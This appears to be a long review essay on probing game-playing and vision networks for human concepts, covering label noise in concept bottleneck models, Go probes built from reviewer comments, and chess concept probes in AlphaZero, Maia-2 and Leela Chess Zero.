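Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested how much wrong concept labels harm a bottleneck model. They flipped each yes/no label with a fixed probability, trained the model on the altered labels and measured how often it identified the right animal. Besides CUB, they used AwA2, a collection of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes.

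They report that 10% noise cut accuracy on CUB by 16.6% and 30% noise cut it by 51%, while 30% noise cut accuracy on AwA2 by only 9.4%. These figures are almost certainly percentage points, because the researchers also describe a fall in concept accuracy from 96.5% to 85.4% as a drop of 11.1%. Accuracy on CUB would then have fallen from 74% to about 58% with 10% noise and to about 23% with 30%. The table gives the exact accuracies at other noise levels, including those for a remedy called sharpness-aware training.

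| Data and training method | No noise | 20% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ordinary training | 74.3% | 50.4% | 4.0% |
| CUB, sharpness-aware training | 79.0% | 54.2% | 5.0% |
| AwA2, ordinary training | 86.5% | 82.3% | 41.9% |
| AwA2, sharpness-aware training | 87.8% | 85.7% | 46.5% |

Noise in the concept labels alone harmed the model almost as much as noise in both the concept labels and the species names, while noise in the species names alone had little effect. Park and colleagues attribute that small effect to the model's second stage, a single linear layer that is too simple to memorize many wrong species names. Van Horn and colleagues had likewise found that when 5% to 15% of the species names in the training data were wrong, the test error of ordinary bird classifiers rose by only about one point.

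Even 10% noise can make half of the positive labels wrong when an attribute is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show an attribute. Flipping 10% of the labels removes 10 correct positives and adds 90 false ones, so 90 of the 180 labeled positives are wrong. With 30% noise, 270 of the 340 labeled positives are wrong. By Menon and colleagues' result, the difference between the average activations of positives and negatives would then shrink to about a sixth of its true size. Measuring such a small difference reliably requires a large number of photographs.

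This probably explains much of the gap between the two collections. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, while AwA2 has about 750 photographs per kind of animal in total. AwA2 also has only 50 kinds, and telling them apart seems to require less precise concepts. Even without added noise, the AwA2 model got only 78.5% of the concepts right but identified 86.5% of the animals. Park and colleagues didn't vary these factors separately, so the explanation is a guess.

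The damage was very uneven. For about 23% of the concepts, accuracy fell by more than the average. With 40% noise, accuracy dropped to 40% for this group but stayed near 99% for the others. Park and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable concepts are more ambiguous and that noise obscures rare concepts. The arithmetic above supports the second explanation. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most for identifying the species were all in the vulnerable group.

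Their remedy has two parts. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights w that still work well after a small disturbance ε:

minimize over w the largest value of L(w + ε) with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ,

where L is the training error and ρ limits the size of the disturbance. With 20% noise on CUB this recovered only 4 of the 24 points lost. It gained slightly more without any noise, so it seems to be a generally better way to train this model and not a specific cure for bad labels.

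The other part of the remedy is to have someone correct the concepts the model is least sure about, those with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. This worked much better. With 20% noise and ordinary training, ten such corrections per photograph raised accuracy from 50% to 82%, whereas correcting ten randomly chosen concepts raised it only to 62%. Adding sharpness-aware training to the targeted corrections brought accuracy to 85%. With 40% noise, however, the full remedy reached only 12%. The corrections also came from the clean labels, so the method needs a person who knows the right answers, and it might be better to have that person provide good labels from the start.

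These results don't show what would happen with a novice's labels. Park and colleagues must have added their noise after the majority vote, because a vote over 30 photographs would have left more than 98% of the labels correct even if 30% of the original labels were randomly wrong. The vote wouldn't correct a novice's confusions, which could have quite a different effect. If every worker called rufous bellies red, the model might still identify the species well, but its "red belly" concept wouldn't match what a birdwatcher means by the term.

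Training a bottleneck model on bad labels also does more damage than probing a finished network with them, because the labels shape the network itself. Wang and Zhang's well-tuned probe lost only four points with 40% noise, although its task was much easier than telling 200 birds apart. Koh and colleagues also probed a finished network, an ordinary species classifier, for the 112 bird concepts. The probes got 9% of the labels wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models, and Koh and colleagues concluded that training a network on the concepts is better than hoping to find them later. But they scored both against the species-level labels. A probe for "red belly" could score well against those labels by recognizing species that usually have a red belly, even in photographs where the belly is out of sight.

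## Go programs probed with the words of human reviewers

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) turned reviewers' comments on amateur games of Go into labels and used them to probe two networks that play the board game. The reviewers had written the comments years earlier for a different purpose, and they could write whatever they liked, whereas the people who labeled birds mostly had to choose from a list or answer yes or no.

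Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more territory than the other. Stones of one color that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Five terms are needed here:

- An **atari** is a move that leaves an opposing group with only one liberty, so it threatens to capture the group on the next turn.
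- An **eye** is an empty space enclosed by stones of one color. The opponent can't capture a group that has two separate eyes.
- A **ko** is a position where the players could capture and recapture single stones forever. The rules forbid recapturing at once.
- A **pincer** is a move that attacks a stone which has approached a corner.
- **Sente** is the initiative. A sente move is one that the opponent has to answer.

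### Comments turned into labels

The comments come from the Go Teaching Ladder, a free service whose volunteers reviewed weaker players' games. It ran from March 1994 to April 2016, according to its last newsletter, *GTL closing down after 22 years* (2016). Tomlin and colleagues describe the reviewers as ranging from amateur to professional strength, and each had to be rated higher than the player under review. But some were far from expert, and the service accepted reviewers as weak as 15 kyu. Go ranks count down from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan.

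Tomlin and colleagues used 9,524 full-board games with 458,182 comments of median length 14 words. They took a list of Go terms from a website and kept the 30 most common in the comments. A position counted as a positive example of "ko" if its comment contained that word, and a negative example if it didn't. They also made labels from 60 control words, such as "the", "white" and "hope". Half were the most frequent words in the comments, and the other half were about as frequent as the Go terms.

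For comparison, they wrote rules that find four patterns directly on the board: the eye, the wall (four or more stones of one color in a row), the cut (a move that keeps two enemy groups apart) and the ladder (a chase that can cross the whole board).

The first network learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and reached 1 kyu on a Go server (about 1900 Elo). The second was ELF OpenGo, a much stronger public program trained by reinforcement learning, like DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. Tomlin and colleagues froze both networks and trained a separate probe for each label at each layer, including the raw board. They tested the probes on held-out positions and reported the AUC at the best layer.

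| Label | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Four rule-defined patterns (average) | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Thirty Go terms in comments (average) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| "pincer" | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "ko" | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| "atari" | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| "eye" | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| "sente" | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| "me" | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| "up" | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The Go terms were clearly easier to predict than the control words. They were also easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from the same network with random weights, so training added information that helps predict what reviewers write about.

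That information is not necessarily the word's meaning. The three most predictable terms for the imitation network were "pincer", "joseki" (a standard sequence of moves, usually in a corner) and "fuseki" (the opening). All three occur mainly early in the game, and a probe could do well on "fuseki" just by detecting that the board is nearly empty. The control word "opponents" reached 0.85 and 0.89, and in ELF OpenGo only "pincer" scored higher. Tomlin and colleagues suspect that such control words appear alongside certain Go concepts.

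### One concept, two words

The list of Go terms included both "eye" and its Japanese equivalent, "me", so the same concept got two sets of labels and two probes. On the same positions, the AUC was 0.67 for "eye" and 0.60 for "me" in the imitation network, and 0.73 and 0.62 in ELF OpenGo.

The obvious reason is that "me", a Japanese Go term for an eye, is also an English pronoun. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, quote a comment on an opening position that includes "To me the 4th line gives influence". Tomlin and colleagues' method would label that position as containing an eye.

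The label-error formula gives a rough idea of how much the pronoun matters. If the pronoun appeared at random and the other uses of "me" were as predictable as "eye", the scores would imply that 41% to 48% of the comments with "me" used the pronoun. The true share is almost certainly much higher, since few people writing in English call an eye a "me". If so, the pronoun doesn't appear at random. Reviewers probably write "to me" when they give an opinion, and they may do that more at some stages of a game than at others, so the probe for "me" may have little to do with eyes.

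The eye rule was one of the four that averaged 0.96 and 0.98, but a researcher with only this probe might conclude that the networks barely represent eyes.

Other terms have a milder form of the same problem. "Up" and "force" have everyday meanings, and both scored below 0.60. "Sente" is ambiguous even among Go players. According to the teaching site Nordic Go Dojo, it can describe a move the opponent has to answer, or the situation of a player who is free to move anywhere because nothing is urgent. A probe for "sente" has to use one direction for both meanings.

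Some concepts are missing because English has no convenient word for them. In *On the challenges of English go terminology*, a Go teacher who trained in Japan describes the term "karai", for a move that works relentlessly at securing territory, sometimes at the expense of more important things. The teacher knows of no English word that is as easy to use. A reviewer might recognize such moves but have no single word for them, and a keyword search would then find nothing. The vocabulary is also old, because the service closed just as programs were overtaking the best human players. Its reviewers had no words for anything people have since learned from those programs.

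### What reviewers leave out

Tomlin and colleagues warn that the comments are noisy. Reviewers often mention things that didn't happen in the game, and they often don't mention atari and eyes, because they and the players already know these are there. Expertise therefore removes labels, since a strong player won't mention an atari they expect the reader to see, even though a beginner might.

The purpose of the reviews makes such omissions more likely. The service told players that a reviewer could point out their mistakes, and asked them to send in close games instead of easy wins. A reviewer has good reason to mention a group's eyes when the group may die for lack of a second one, but little reason when the group is safe. As with Misra and colleagues' photo captions, a probe trained on these labels would learn something like "eye worth mentioning".

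Suppose the true AUC is 0.97 for the commented terms too, and it falls to 0.70 only because of labeling errors, where a comment omits a concept that is on the board or mentions one that isn't. By the formula, the share of wrong positives and the share of wrong negatives would then have to add up to about 0.57. If every mention were correct, about 57% of the positions without the word would have to contain the concept. That isn't absurd for eyes, because many boards have an eye somewhere by the middle of the game, but it would be for pincers.

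The calculation is only an illustration, because the formula assumes random errors and reviewers don't choose their words at random. The thirty terms and the four patterns are also mostly different concepts. Tomlin and colleagues didn't try to write rules for vague terms such as "sente" and "influence", and a probe might do badly on those even with perfect labels.

Three of the four patterns allow a closer comparison, because "eye", "wall" and "cut" are also among the thirty terms. The probes for these three words had an average AUC of 0.67 in the imitation network and 0.71 in ELF OpenGo, almost the same as for all thirty. "Influence" scored higher than "eye" in the imitation network. Vagueness is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. The rule and the word still don't match exactly, however. The wall rule counts any four stones in a row, while a reviewer who writes "wall"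 usually has a particular one in mind and thinks it matters.

Probes also worked best at different depths for the two kinds of label, in early layers for the rule-defined patterns and in middle or late layers for most of the words. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that comments describe abstract ideas that simple rules can't capture. It could also be that late layers mostly contain information relevant to choosing a move, which is what reviewers write about.

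Tomlin and colleagues didn't count how often reviewers left out an eye or an atari, so the claim that expertise leads reviewers to omit labels is plausible but unmeasured. Older research on how Go players talk complicates it. Saito and Yoshikawa (1996), in *A Protocol Study of Problem Solving in the Game of Go*, recorded players thinking aloud in twelve matches and noted that players seem to say more, and in more depth, as their expertise increases. Yoshikawa, Kojima and Saito (1999), in *Relations between skill and the use of terms*, found that even people who know many Go terms use them differently depending on their skill. In two-player teams that could talk freely, experts often used Go terms and understood each other without a full explanation, while intermediate players discussed their plans, also using many Go terms.

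What an expert leaves out therefore seems to depend on the audience. Strong players can be brief with each other, but a reviewer was writing for a weaker player and may have explained more than usual.

### How to split the reviewers by strength

Tomlin and colleagues don't break down their results by reviewer strength, and nobody else seems to have published such a breakdown. The Go Teaching Ladder has the data for one. According to its *On this site*, the archive lists the reviewer's rating and both players' ranks for every review, and all the reviews can be downloaded together.

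The simplest test would be to count how often reviewers of each rank mention the ataris in front of them. This needs no network, because a rule can decide exactly whether a move is an atari. If expertise leads reviewers to omit labels, higher-ranked reviewers should mention a smaller share of the ataris.

The second step would be to apply the earlier test for novices and experts, training one probe on comments by dan-level reviewers and another on the same number of comments by kyu-level reviewers. For atari and eyes, researchers could also use the rules of Go to make test labels that don't depend on either group. These would show which group's probe comes closer to the definition.

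The main obstacle is that the Go Teaching Ladder assigned each player a reviewer about five stones (roughly five ranks) stronger. Strong reviewers therefore mostly commented on strong players' games, which contain different positions. *On Move Pattern Trends in a Large Go Games Corpus* (2012) used games from the same archive to summarize the typical move patterns of players at each rank from 30 kyu to 4 dan. The main dimension along which these summaries varied correlated with rank at 0.979. A difference between the two probes could therefore come entirely from the games.

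One remedy is to compare only reviews of players with the same rank, if there are enough of them. The service also let reviewers of 7 kyu or weaker send in their reviews for a slightly stronger player to comment on, so some games may have comments from two people, though the second was mainly commenting on the first one's remarks. It would be cleaner to pay players of several ranks to comment on the same games without seeing each other's work.

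Ananthula and Kumarappan used rank only to filter the archive, keeping about 69,000 positions whose reviewers were 1 dan or higher. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, kept the reviewers' comments but added rule-based labels for five terms, including atari. The program checks the terms in a fixed order, starting with atari, and gives each move only the first term that fits, so a hane (a move that bends around the opponent's stones) is not labeled as a hane if it is also an atari.

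Chen and colleagues used this data to fine-tune LoGos, a language model that plays Go. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, had trained LoGos partly on 100,000 Go comments. In 88% of their test positions, the version that Chen and colleagues started from chose a move recommended by KataGo, a very strong Go program.

The test used 1,000 pairs of positions that differ only in the location of one stone, which makes the same move an atari in one position but not in the other. The fine-tuned model classified the move correctly in both positions for only 14.6% of the pairs, and labeled it an atari in both for 58.1%. For 91.8% of the pairs, it correctly classified a different move, elsewhere on the board, as not an atari in either position. Apparently, the model had learned what the surroundings of an atari look like but did not reliably count liberties.

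These are the model's answers, not probe results, so its activations might still contain the distinction. The same pairs would be a good test for probes trained on reviewers' comments. An AUC of 0.73 for "atari" could mean that the probe detects ataris imperfectly, or that it detects the kind of fight in which reviewers use the word. Moving one stone would help distinguish the two.

### Professionals look at patterns from a Go network

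Researchers can also extract patterns from a network first and ask experts about them afterwards. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, did this with the part of KataGo that estimates p, White's probability of winning. They measured White's advantage as v = log(p / (1 − p)), chose ten stones on a board, and computed v for all 1,024 combinations of keeping or removing each of these stones.

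From these values they calculated how much a set of stones matters as a combination. For two stones, the basic formula is

joint effect = v(both) − v(only the first) − v(only the second) + v(neither).

The result is zero if each stone adds the same amount whether or not the other is there. Larger sets use a longer sum of the same kind. Zhou and colleagues also included a version for sets where any one stone is enough to produce the effect.

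Most sets had almost no joint effect, but a single position usually still had 100 to 250 that did, too many for a person to study. The researchers therefore looked for smaller combinations of stones that recurred in many of these sets, and marked 50 by hand with guidance from professional players. Each combination got a share of the effect of every set that contained it. For example, a combination of three stones got three fifths of the effect of a set of five. The rule for dividing the effects comes from *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023).

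The professionals could explain many of the results. In one game, adding a certain white stone to a combination lowered its value for White, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other results confused them. They couldn't explain why, in the same game, replacing one stone in a combination of three with another changed its value for White from +1.00 to −1.15. A value of +1.00 multiplies White's odds of winning by about 2.7, while −1.15 divides them by about 3.2.

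Zhou and colleagues present these conflicts as new insights into Go, but the evidence for that is weak. The professionals also co-wrote the paper, which doesn't report how many of the 50 combinations they understood. The method also removes stones, which produces boards unlike those in real games. The researchers found that the network's estimates leveled off when one color had many more stones than the other, and they had to correct for it. A value that puzzles a professional could reflect knowledge that people lack, or the network's inaccuracy on unusual boards. Researchers could test this by teaching players the unfamiliar shapes and seeing whether they play better.

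Zheng and colleagues also had professionals choose the stones and mark classical shapes. They report that the results agreed with the players' understanding and could help the players find new interpretations of standard openings. In both studies, the experts' knowledge affected which combinations got attention, even though the values came from the network. The method can still reveal that a combination matters when nobody has a word for it, which a search through reviewers' comments can't do. But to train a probe for one of the confusing shapes, someone would first have to work out what it has in common with shapes in other games.

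## Chess programs probed for concepts people had already defined

Chess players and programmers have turned many of their concepts into exact rules, so a computer can label as many positions as a researcher wants. It labels every instance that fits a rule, whereas human labelers can overlook instances or leave them out because they are obvious to the reader, as the Go reviewers seem to have done. But someone still has to decide which concepts to write rules for and exactly what each rule counts.

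McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used such rules to probe the network in DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. The network takes a position and estimates the result of the game and the probability of each move. A separate search procedure uses both estimates to choose a move. The researchers, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, probed only the network.

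McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a leading chess engine. Its programmers wrote its evaluation of a position by hand. The evaluation adds up points for material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and several other things. Counting the values for each side and each phase of the game separately gives the 93 concepts. McGrath and colleagues also programmed 116 concepts that were more specific, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, or how many isolated pawns a player has.

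The researchers computed every concept for positions from 100,000 human games. They trained the probes for numerical concepts on 100,000 different positions and tested them on another 30,000. For yes/no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

### A sparse probe and two controls

Each of the 20 layers they studied has 16,384 activations. For a numerical concept with value c, the probe's weights w and constant b minimize

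average of (w·z + b − c)² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of w and b),

where z is the list of activations and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. This makes it harder for the probe to work out the concept by itself from a mass of unrelated information. For yes/no concepts, McGrath and colleagues put w·z + b through the sigmoid function first.

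They scored numerical concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. An r² of 0.75 means the average squared error is a quarter of what guessing the average would give. For yes/no concepts, the score was twice the accuracy minus 1, so 90% accuracy scored 0.8.

One control trained the same probe on the raw board. If that probe does just as well, the original result is no evidence that the network computes the concept. The number of pieces a player has, for example, is easy to read from the input and from every layer. The other control replaced the concept with random numbers, to check that the probe couldn't fit any set of values just because there were so many activations.

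Many concepts were much easier to read from the trained network than from the board. Probes predicted Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers, once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. They could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, and their accuracy rose from layer to layer. A second training run gave similar results. AlphaZero evidently learned much of what people had put into Stockfish without using human games.

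### What a low score can mean

Other concepts had low scores at every layer, and a few stayed near zero. Many of these were about pawns. One was the number of a player's own pawns on squares of the same color as their only bishop. Chess teachers care about this number because such pawns block the bishop. The input includes the positions of the pawns and the bishop, but the count depends on combining them, which a linear probe can't do on its own.

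A probe may predict a Stockfish term poorly even if AlphaZero has the concept, because AlphaZero might weigh the concept's parts differently. Stockfish's "threats" term is a weighted sum of several kinds of threat. The probe can recover this term if the network stores each kind separately, but not if it stores only a sum with different weights. For example, suppose there are two kinds of threat, which vary independently and by the same amount. If Stockfish gives one three times the weight of the other and the network stores only their unweighted sum, the best possible probe has an r² of 0.8, even though both programs detect every threat.

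The network might also store the concept in a form that a sparse probe can't read. McGrath and colleagues imagine one activation per square, each active when a queen on that square can be captured. The sparsity penalty could lead the probe to use only the squares where this happens often. If those squares account for 80% of capturable queens, the probe would get 90% of a balanced test right and score 0.8, although the network has all the information. Pawns outnumber every other type of piece, so the penalty may lower scores for pawn concepts most.

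The overall term for threats had a fairly low score, but the probes did well on specific threats, such as capturing the queen or giving checkmate. This is some evidence against the simplest explanation, that the program doesn't represent threats. It clearly represents those specific ones, so either it weights threats differently from the overall term or it stores much of the rest in a way that the probe misses. No comparable check shows that the pawn concepts are present, so their low scores remain ambiguous.

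### Errors that exposed the label

McGrath and colleagues also examined the 0.05% of test positions (about 15 of 30,000) where the probe for Stockfish's total score had the largest squared errors. In 12 of these, the probe's score was more favorable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen.

Unlike the label, the probe gave White credit for the queen, because the two programs search differently. Stockfish plays out a sequence of captures before it applies its evaluation, so its programmers never needed the evaluation to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the next capture.

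Most chess players would have agreed with the probe about who was better in those positions. The rule had computed what its programmers intended, but its "total evaluation" was meant only for positions with no important captures pending. A researcher who looked only at the r² would have counted these cases against the network.

The example is small, and McGrath and colleagues expect that many prediction errors are failures of the probe. But it came from the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried, so they didn't search for a favorable case. The method also depends on expertise after the labeling is done, because someone who didn't know chess could have looked at the 12 boards without noticing what they had in common.

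McGrath and colleagues used Stockfish 8 and their own rules as the ground truth, a choice they call "in itself arbitrary". Another engine or version of Stockfish would give different values, and no grandmaster judges positions exactly as Stockfish does.

Rules can also contain mistakes. The paper's table describes a doubled pawn as "one or more" pawns of one color on a file, whereas players mean two or more. The mistake is presumably only in the table, but a program that contained it would systematically label single pawns as doubled.

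### What the list leaves out

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their 209 concepts leave out much of what people know about chess. Kramnik's part in the study gives an idea of what a list can miss. Before seeing any of the probe results, he looked at 100 games from each of three pairings between versions of AlphaZero at different stages of training and described how the versions differed.

Much of what he noticed was on the list of predefined concepts. He thought that the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it judged material better, and that later improvements had a lot to do with king safety. This fits a separate analysis in which the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from Stockfish's terms. In that analysis, material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000.

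But Kramnik also remarked that AlphaZero seemed to acquire tactical skill (finding short forcing sequences) before positional skill (planning further ahead), and no concept on the list made that distinction. To test his impression, the researchers had successive versions play from ten tactical and ten positional openings he chose. The version from step 64,000 outperformed the one from step 32,000 by 365 points on the Elo scale of playing strength in the tactical openings and by 343 in the positional ones. For the next pair of versions, the gaps were 152 and 123. The researchers call these small differences between tactical and positional gains circumstantial evidence, but the idea they tested came from an expert who could use his own words.

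Stockfish's developers made a neural network its main evaluation in 2020, but researchers still use the older hand-written terms. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, by Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), uses Stockfish 8's terms to stay comparable with earlier work, and warns that the network it studies probably has features that don't match them. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) uses ten of Stockfish's evaluation terms as its "human-understandable" concepts. A list of terms from 2016 leaves out anything players have learned since. Researchers can look for those newer concepts by splitting up a network's activations without labels, as McGrath and colleagues also began to do.

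### Labels that describe the best move

People can also label chess positions by hand. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They took their labels from the Strategic Test Suite, which was made for testing chess engines. It has 15 themes with 100 positions each, according to jomega, in *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*. Lomasov and colleagues used six of the themes, including "Knight Outposts", "Center Control" and "Advancement of f/g/h Pawns".

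They also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that makes memorized openings useless by shuffling the pieces behind the pawns at the start. Players rated above 2200 Elo, who are very strong amateurs or better, labeled 40 positions for each of the six themes.

The table gives the average accuracy over the six themes, in percent, for three kinds of probe.

| Probe | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
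|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse concept vector | 82.1 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| Logistic regression | 76.5 | 69.3 | 65.3 |
| Small neural network | 62.5 | 55.1 | 59.5 |

The highest accuracy in standard chess was 85.7%, for "Pawn Play in the Center". Accuracy also fell with depth. It reached about 85% in layers 2 to 5 but was typically 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns and that its deeper layers drift toward "alien" representations.

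The labels are narrower than their names suggest. In *STS (v3.0)*, swami (2009), one of the suite's two creators, announced the knight theme and explained that every answer is a knight move that heads for the center, regroups or takes over a weak square. The theme therefore describes the best move, and a position with a good knight already on an outpost doesn't qualify if the best move is something else. In *STS (v12.0)*, Swaminathan (2010) limited "Center Control" to moves that post a piece in the center and excluded pawn moves, although pawns are a normal way to control the center. The answers in *STS (v8.0)* advance one of the three pawns on the king's side.

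For the knight theme, the suite's creators started with about 190 candidate positions and kept 100, after at least two of the strong engines available in 2009 had agreed on the best move in hours of analysis. But when jomega gave the newer Stockfish 14 three seconds per position, it chose a different move from the listed one in 220 of the suite's 1,500 positions. Some of the listed moves may therefore not be best, and in those positions the theme label would be wrong by the suite's own standard.

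### Are the deeper layers alien?

Each position is labeled with only one theme, so a position labeled with the pawn theme may also contain a good outpost for a knight. If Lomasov and colleagues took their negatives from other themes, some of those negatives were unlabeled examples of the concept being probed. This could lower the scores in every layer, but it doesn't explain why the scores fall with depth, because the labels are the same in all layers.

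The samples were also very small. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into fifths and tests on each fifth after training on the other four. This left 80 positive training examples per theme in standard chess and 32 in Chess960, for probes that mostly read 1,024 activations. McGrath and colleagues had at least 50,000 examples for every yes/no concept. Training on Chess960 alone often gave worse results on Chess960 than training on standard chess. Lomasov and colleagues found this counterintuitive, but the Chess960 probes had less than half as many training examples, which could easily cause it.

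The neural network probe shows how much the fitting mattered. This probe received the activations for the whole input, while the other two received only those for the move the chess network had chosen. It could have made the same predictions as logistic regression by using only the activations for that move, but it failed to learn this, and its accuracy in standard chess was 14 points lower on average.

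The decline with depth is unlikely to be due to chance alone, because it appeared for most themes and all three kinds of probe. However, it may be due to the choice of activations. The chess network receives the board as a line of text, followed by a move. A move from h2 to h4 strongly suggests the f/g/h pawn theme, and only a knight can move from f3 to e5. When the network chose the listed move, a probe could have detected the theme in early layers simply because they still contained the move. Deeper layers have to convert the move into an estimate of how good it is, and they no longer need to keep its details. A probe trained on the move alone, like McGrath and colleagues' probe of the raw board, would test this explanation, but Lomasov and colleagues report no such control.

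AlphaZero also seems to use some information and then discard it. The scores for Stockfish's threats and imbalance terms peaked in early layers and then dropped sharply, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that these were probably intermediate steps in a longer calculation. The information could also have survived in a form that a linear probe can't read. The mate-threat concept, however, became easier to detect with depth, which would be unexpected if deep layers were generally unlike human concepts.

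Sandmann and colleagues found human-like preferences in the late layers of Leela Chess Zero, another strong chess network. They fed the activations of each layer directly into the part of the network that chooses a move, to see what it would play if the computation stopped there. For each Stockfish term, they then calculated

expected change = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the term if it is played).

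Early and middle layers favored aggressive moves, while late layers increasingly favored moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. In some puzzles, a middle layer found the winning move, often a sacrifice, but the final output replaced it with a safer one. Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of a large set of such puzzles. The late layers' preference for safer moves is a concept any chess coach would understand.

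The Chess960 results are open to a similar objection. Accuracy fell by seven to eight points on average when the researchers moved from standard chess to Chess960. Memorized patterns may be part of the reason, but the labelers also changed. The suite's creators labeled best moves with the help of engines, while the Chess960 experts chose positions that clearly exemplified a concept. If the experts were labeling the position and not its best move, the same theme name covered two different concepts. Having the experts label some of the suite's positions too would show how far the two sets of labels agree.

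### A network set to play badly

All of these labels came from strong players or from rules, so they don't show what weaker players would contribute. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this by studying Maia-2, a network trained to predict human players' moves, including their mistakes. The user sets the players' rating to one of 11 levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The researchers could therefore vary the skill level while keeping the network's weights and the positions fixed.

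The researchers wrote rules for 172 yes/no concepts. Most concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, and the rest include forks, pins and open files. Some rules needed an arbitrary cut-off. For example, a king counted as in danger when the opponent attacked at least five of the squares around it. The probes used up to 10,000 positions per concept, half of which contained the concept.

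The probes averaged about 96% accuracy in both layers the researchers tested, and accuracy hardly changed with the skill setting. For a typical concept, the standard deviation across the 11 settings was 0.57 percentage points. A probe trained at the highest setting was still about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest, so the concept vectors were also mostly shared across settings.

Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low skill settings and finds the best move at high ones. For 71 of the concepts, they retrained only the final layer, which turns activations into moves, on positions where the best move deals with that concept. On new positions of the same kind, Maia-2 then chose the best move 82.8% of the time at the lowest settings, up from 14.4%. When they trained the final layer only on activations from the highest setting, the share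 was still 80.0%.

The retrained layers mostly did worse than the original on positions selected for other concepts, so the retraining didn't produce a generally stronger player. But it left the activations unchanged, so it could not have added any information to them. When Maia-2 imitates a weak player and leaves a piece hanging, its activations usually still contain the information that the piece is under attack, and the network uses that information differently.

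The design of Maia-2 makes this less surprising. The first part of the network processes the board without the rating, which enters only afterwards, so the network can work out facts such as which pieces are pinned before the skill setting has any effect. The concepts also cover only the current position. Jiao and colleagues didn't test planning several moves ahead, where a low skill setting might well remove information.

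Maia-2 is not evidence that weak players would make good labelers. It imitates their moves, not their thoughts, and it needs the same information at every skill setting because one network has to imitate players of all ratings. A player rated 1100 who loses a bishop may not have seen the attack, may have seen it and misjudged it, or may not know that the position contains a "pin". These explanations would lead to different labels, and the move alone doesn't show which one is correct.

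Chess would be a good place to test this, since ratings measure skill precisely and labels for many concepts can be checked against the rules. Researchers could ask players of different strengths to mark pins, forks and hanging pieces in the same positions, once by answering yes or no for each concept and once in free comments. They could then run the earlier test for novices and experts on each group's labels.

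## Chess concepts found without labels and shown to players

A probe for pins or king safety can only find a concept that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts without using labels, then tried to teach what they found to four of the best chess players in the world (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; revised version published in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). Nobody's vocabulary limits this kind of search, but skill may still matter afterwards, because someone has to understand the result.

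### AlphaZero's choices in place of labels

AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations, estimating how good they are and spending more time on the promising ones. Schut and colleagues used the positions along the line of play it preferred as positive examples and those along a clearly worse line it had rejected as negative ones. They left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary.

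Let z⁺(t) be the activations in one layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) the activations after t moves of the rejected one. The concept vector v is the solution to this problem:

minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every t.

The constraint requires the preferred line to score at least as high on the concept as the rejected line after every move. Minimizing the sum pushes most of the weights to zero, as the penalty does in McGrath and colleagues' probes. A vector of zeros would solve the problem as written, so a working version also has to require some minimum difference. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added rejected lines that branched off from the preferred one a few moves later, to rule out vectors that fitted the first comparison by accident.

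Schut and colleagues call the result a dynamic concept because it describes a sequence of positions. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extended the idea to Leela Chess Zero, using sparse autoencoders designed to find features that differ between better and worse lines of play.

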